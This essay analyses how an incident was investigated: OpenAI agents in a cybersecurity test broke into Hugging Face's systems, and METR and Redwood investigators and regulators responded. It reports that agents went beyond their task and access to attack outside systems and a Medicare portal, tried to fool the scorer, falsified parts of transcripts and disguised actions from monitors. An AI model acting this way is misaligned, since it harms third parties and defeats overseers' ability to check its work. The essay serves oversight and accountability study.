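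Hugging Face had first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, so it also avoided sending stolen credentials to another firm. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that companies shouldn't assume their investigation tools will work on real attack material.

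The log showed what the intruders had done, but not where they came from. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was behind them. It reasonably but wrongly considered that it might be a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving, or an openly available one without restrictions.

In late July, Hugging Face published a fuller account of the incident. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called it extremely detailed, and Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). The agents had used a computer outside both companies as a base. While shutting the intrusion down, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that computer, and comparing them with its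 own logs helped it reconstruct the actions.

Even with these extra logs, the account was probably wrong about some things that only OpenAI's records could settle. Hugging Face refers to "the agent", but the outside researchers later counted about 700 that had taken part. Hugging Face also tentatively inferred that the aim was to steal the solutions to the test. The researchers read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that had no valid solution, so they were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

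OpenAI's own documents are somewhere in between. Its technical report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, while its summary adds that many agents already had the answers they needed and continued because of what they believed about the scorer. So even people with access to the agents' reasoning emphasized different motives. The hundreds of agents may not have shared a single motive.

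OpenAI could have learned a lot without Hugging Face's help. Its agents had been posting messages about material on Hugging Face since 8 July. But nobody was looking for a connection, and on 17 July OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face whether the unknown attackers had affected its data.

The two companies connected their investigations by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the news that the credentials no longer worked as the moment OpenAI realised it was looking at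 the same incident.

Hugging Face's records had therefore contained a clue to the source, but a server name is easy to overlook among thousands of events, and attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. Hugging Face might have taken much longer to identify the source if OpenAI had not called. If Hugging Face had kept quiet about the break-in, OpenAI would have had a list of stolen credentials but no particular reason to think anyone had used them for an attack on this scale.

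### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI's first public statement left many questions open. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July executives at other AI companies were demanding details, including how the agents had justified their behaviour to themselves. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" and asked for the details to be released so that others could study them (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). On 29 July OpenAI (2026) added to its original announcement that the security firm CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's understanding of the break-in, and that METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, were assessing the models' behaviour.

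CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers, much as Exponent had worked for Cruise. METR and Redwood had a different arrangement, which *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail.

Wijk and Cotra came from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After each of their first two visits they complained of gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back, so they ended up spending six days there between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and worked mainly from two collections of data:

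- about 1,300 *transcripts*, each of which contains the actions of one agent and its full chain of thought;
- a copy of the message board from 20 July, in which they identified over 70,000 messages and files sent by about 1,200 agents.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could not be used to estimate what share of the agents joined the attack, because OpenAI had picked them for having joined it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first set, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. From these, the investigators calculated that over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it.

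They also tested how complete the new set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts lacked some of what the agent had done, so they could read only a bit over 90% of the activity.

More time also let the investigators correct plain misreadings. Until their third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, their report would presumably have contained this mistake.

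The investigators could not read the whole record in six days, as many of the transcripts were as long as a shelf of books. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent found behaviour concerning, but a second excused it because the agent in the transcript had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

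GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped with the analysis, was also one of the two models in the attack. It accounted for about 5% of the agents, and the unreleased research model for the rest. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis, but that would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor or finding a capable model to run on the premises.

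### The questions nobody outside OpenAI examined

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The table compares the resulting report with OpenAI's own.

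| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what did the agents do? | Answered | Answered |
| How did the agents reason about what they were doing? | Answered at length | Answered, with examples |
| Did they work together, and did they hide anything? | Answered at length | Answered more briefly |
| How did this behaviour arise in training? | Out of scope | Answered in part |
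| How far did the agents get into each company's systems? | Out of scope | Answered |
| Did the safeguards work, and will the new ones? | Out of scope | Answered by its own assessment |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope | Not answered |
| Whom did the team that saw the agents in May tell? | Out of scope | Not answered |
| Why did staff let the test continue on 27 June? | Out of scope | Not answered |

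The investigators concentrated almost entirely on the agents rather than the people. This was sensible, since they were experts on model behaviour and had six days, and their findings about the agents are much richer than anything an outsider could have learned from OpenAI's report. But a forum in Bovens's sense would want to ask OpenAI the last two questions, because they concern human decisions that might have prevented the break-in. The May observation also fell outside the agreed dates, and the only account of it comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing its processes.

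Neither report serves as a check on the other. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication, and their job did not include confirming its claims. A reader who knows that outsiders investigated the incident could easily assume that they verified OpenAI's timeline.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited the public version to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, citing intellectual property. The private version that the investigators gave OpenAI had over a hundred. They paraphrased some of the omitted excerpts in the public version and marked where they had done so. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

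The investigators addressed the redactions with a statement at the top that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is clever, because if a company insisted on hiding something important, the investigators would say so publicly. Readers still depend on the investigators' judgement of what is important.

Critics want investigators to have the kind of access air-crash investigators have. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has the legal power to demand records and decides which questions to pursue. Airlines and aircraft makers provide technical help but cannot edit its findings. An AI investigator with similar powers could have started with the observation in May and interviewed the staff on call on 27 June, even if OpenAI objected.

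Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote why they accepted less. METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh experience would make companies less willing to let outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledge that these considerations affected their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated the redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

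The investigators were probably right to accept OpenAI's terms, since the company had no obligation to let them in. They obtained over a thousand unredacted transcripts and published findings that were awkward for OpenAI. But the same reasoning would apply just as well to worse terms. An investigator who needs the company's permission always has some reason to be agreeable, and readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical. A legal right of access would largely remove this problem, because the company could not retaliate by refusing access next time.

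A criminal investigation could also compel OpenAI to produce records. Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But prosecutors would be looking for an offence, and employees who fear prosecution are less likely to explain frankly why they thought the test could continue. This is one reason air-crash investigators work separately from the police.

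### When the system under review can write to the record

Like some employees in the survey of practitioners, AI agents can tamper with the records that others use to check them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out, since a good forgery is hard to notice. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents had read that such a scorer might check how they had reached an answer, and didn't know that OpenAI's version didn't.

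OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors read. The apparent conflict with the 7% figure could arise because the investigators received different logs from these, or because OpenAI's reviewers didn't find the same cases. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know where each log came from and which logs the agents could reach.

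A claim about an agent can be audited only if someone other than the agent holds a record that could show the claim to be false. The claims in the three reports vary widely in how well they meet this standard.

Hugging Face's statement that its published software was clean is the strongest of these three claims, because the company can check the software against earlier copies without trusting any log that the agents wrote. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack is a little weaker, but it rests on both the transcripts and the message board, and the investigators traced messages from one to the other. The finding that the agents wanted to fool a scorer rather than people is weaker still, because the only record of their motives is what they wrote in their chains of thought.

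For an AI agent, the independent second record that Brandes proposed could come from the network, the service that the agent contacted, or a machine that the agent has no permission to change. This incident showed that restricting permissions is not enough, so the record should preferably be on a separate system. Hugging Face's logs would be an obvious candidate. The investigators' two main sources both came from OpenAI, and matching a sample of transcripts against Hugging Face's 17,600 reconstructed actions would have usefully tested whether agents had done things that their transcripts concealed.

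A model writes its chain of thought while it acts, which makes it better evidence than the after-the-fact accounts that Reed and colleagues warned about. In this incident, some agents openly wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined in, while others wrote the same thing and refused.

On the other hand, only the model under review writes its chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents showed little interest in disguising it, even while working out how to disguise their actions. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If many agents believed this, their frankness may have depended on it. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Future models may learn from published accounts of this incident that somebody reads their reasoning, and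 it's unclear how they will respond.

OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model it began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor. An overseer who relied on the chain of thought to understand the July incident may therefore learn less from it after a similar one, just as agents become able to do more damage. This is a good reason to collect the other kinds of record now.

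### The Medicare notification

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it discovered the connection, but it was much slower to tell the Australian government about another incident. In June 2026, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, at least ten days and possibly nearly six weeks later.

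This was a failure of notification, whatever the agents did inside the portal. By August, OpenAI knew who was responsible, which Hugging Face had not known in July. A government that has not been alerted has no reason to examine its logs from June, and some of them may be deleted on an ordinary schedule before anybody asks for them. OpenAI could give its own account of the event, but Australia would need its own records to check it.

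The timing is also awkward for OpenAI because the Australian government heard about the portal fifteen days after the company promised clearer rules on who decides when to notify affected parties. OpenAI made that promise in its technical report of 26 August.

### Evaluators inside AI companies, and models that nobody releases

Under another of OpenAI's promised changes, responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff confirmed that the alert of 27 June was real, so under this rule they would have been expected to stop the test if OpenAI's system had put the alert in the most severe class. That condition matters because the people who looked at the evidence in June evidently did not think it was severe.

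A more ambitious idea is to have independent evaluators working inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed his company to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the message board in May, when the observation was still fresh and lawyers were not yet involved. The plan's success will depend on details such as whether evaluators can see security alerts, whom they may tell, and whether the company can dismiss them.

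The voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September includes a role for outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord creates no legal duty, so it gives auditors no way to obtain records that a company wants to withhold.

Incident-reporting laws have a different weakness, because they often apply only once a company puts a product on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. The EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It does require makers of the most capable general-purpose models on the market to report serious incidents, and GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available. Any duty to report this incident under the Act might therefore depend on the 5% of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,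 and on whether the break-in qualified as a serious incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer. It covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a model in-house. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that a break-in with no injuries, by agents in a cybersecurity test, meets neither condition. A regulator could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, but would need the agents' transcripts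 to make the case.
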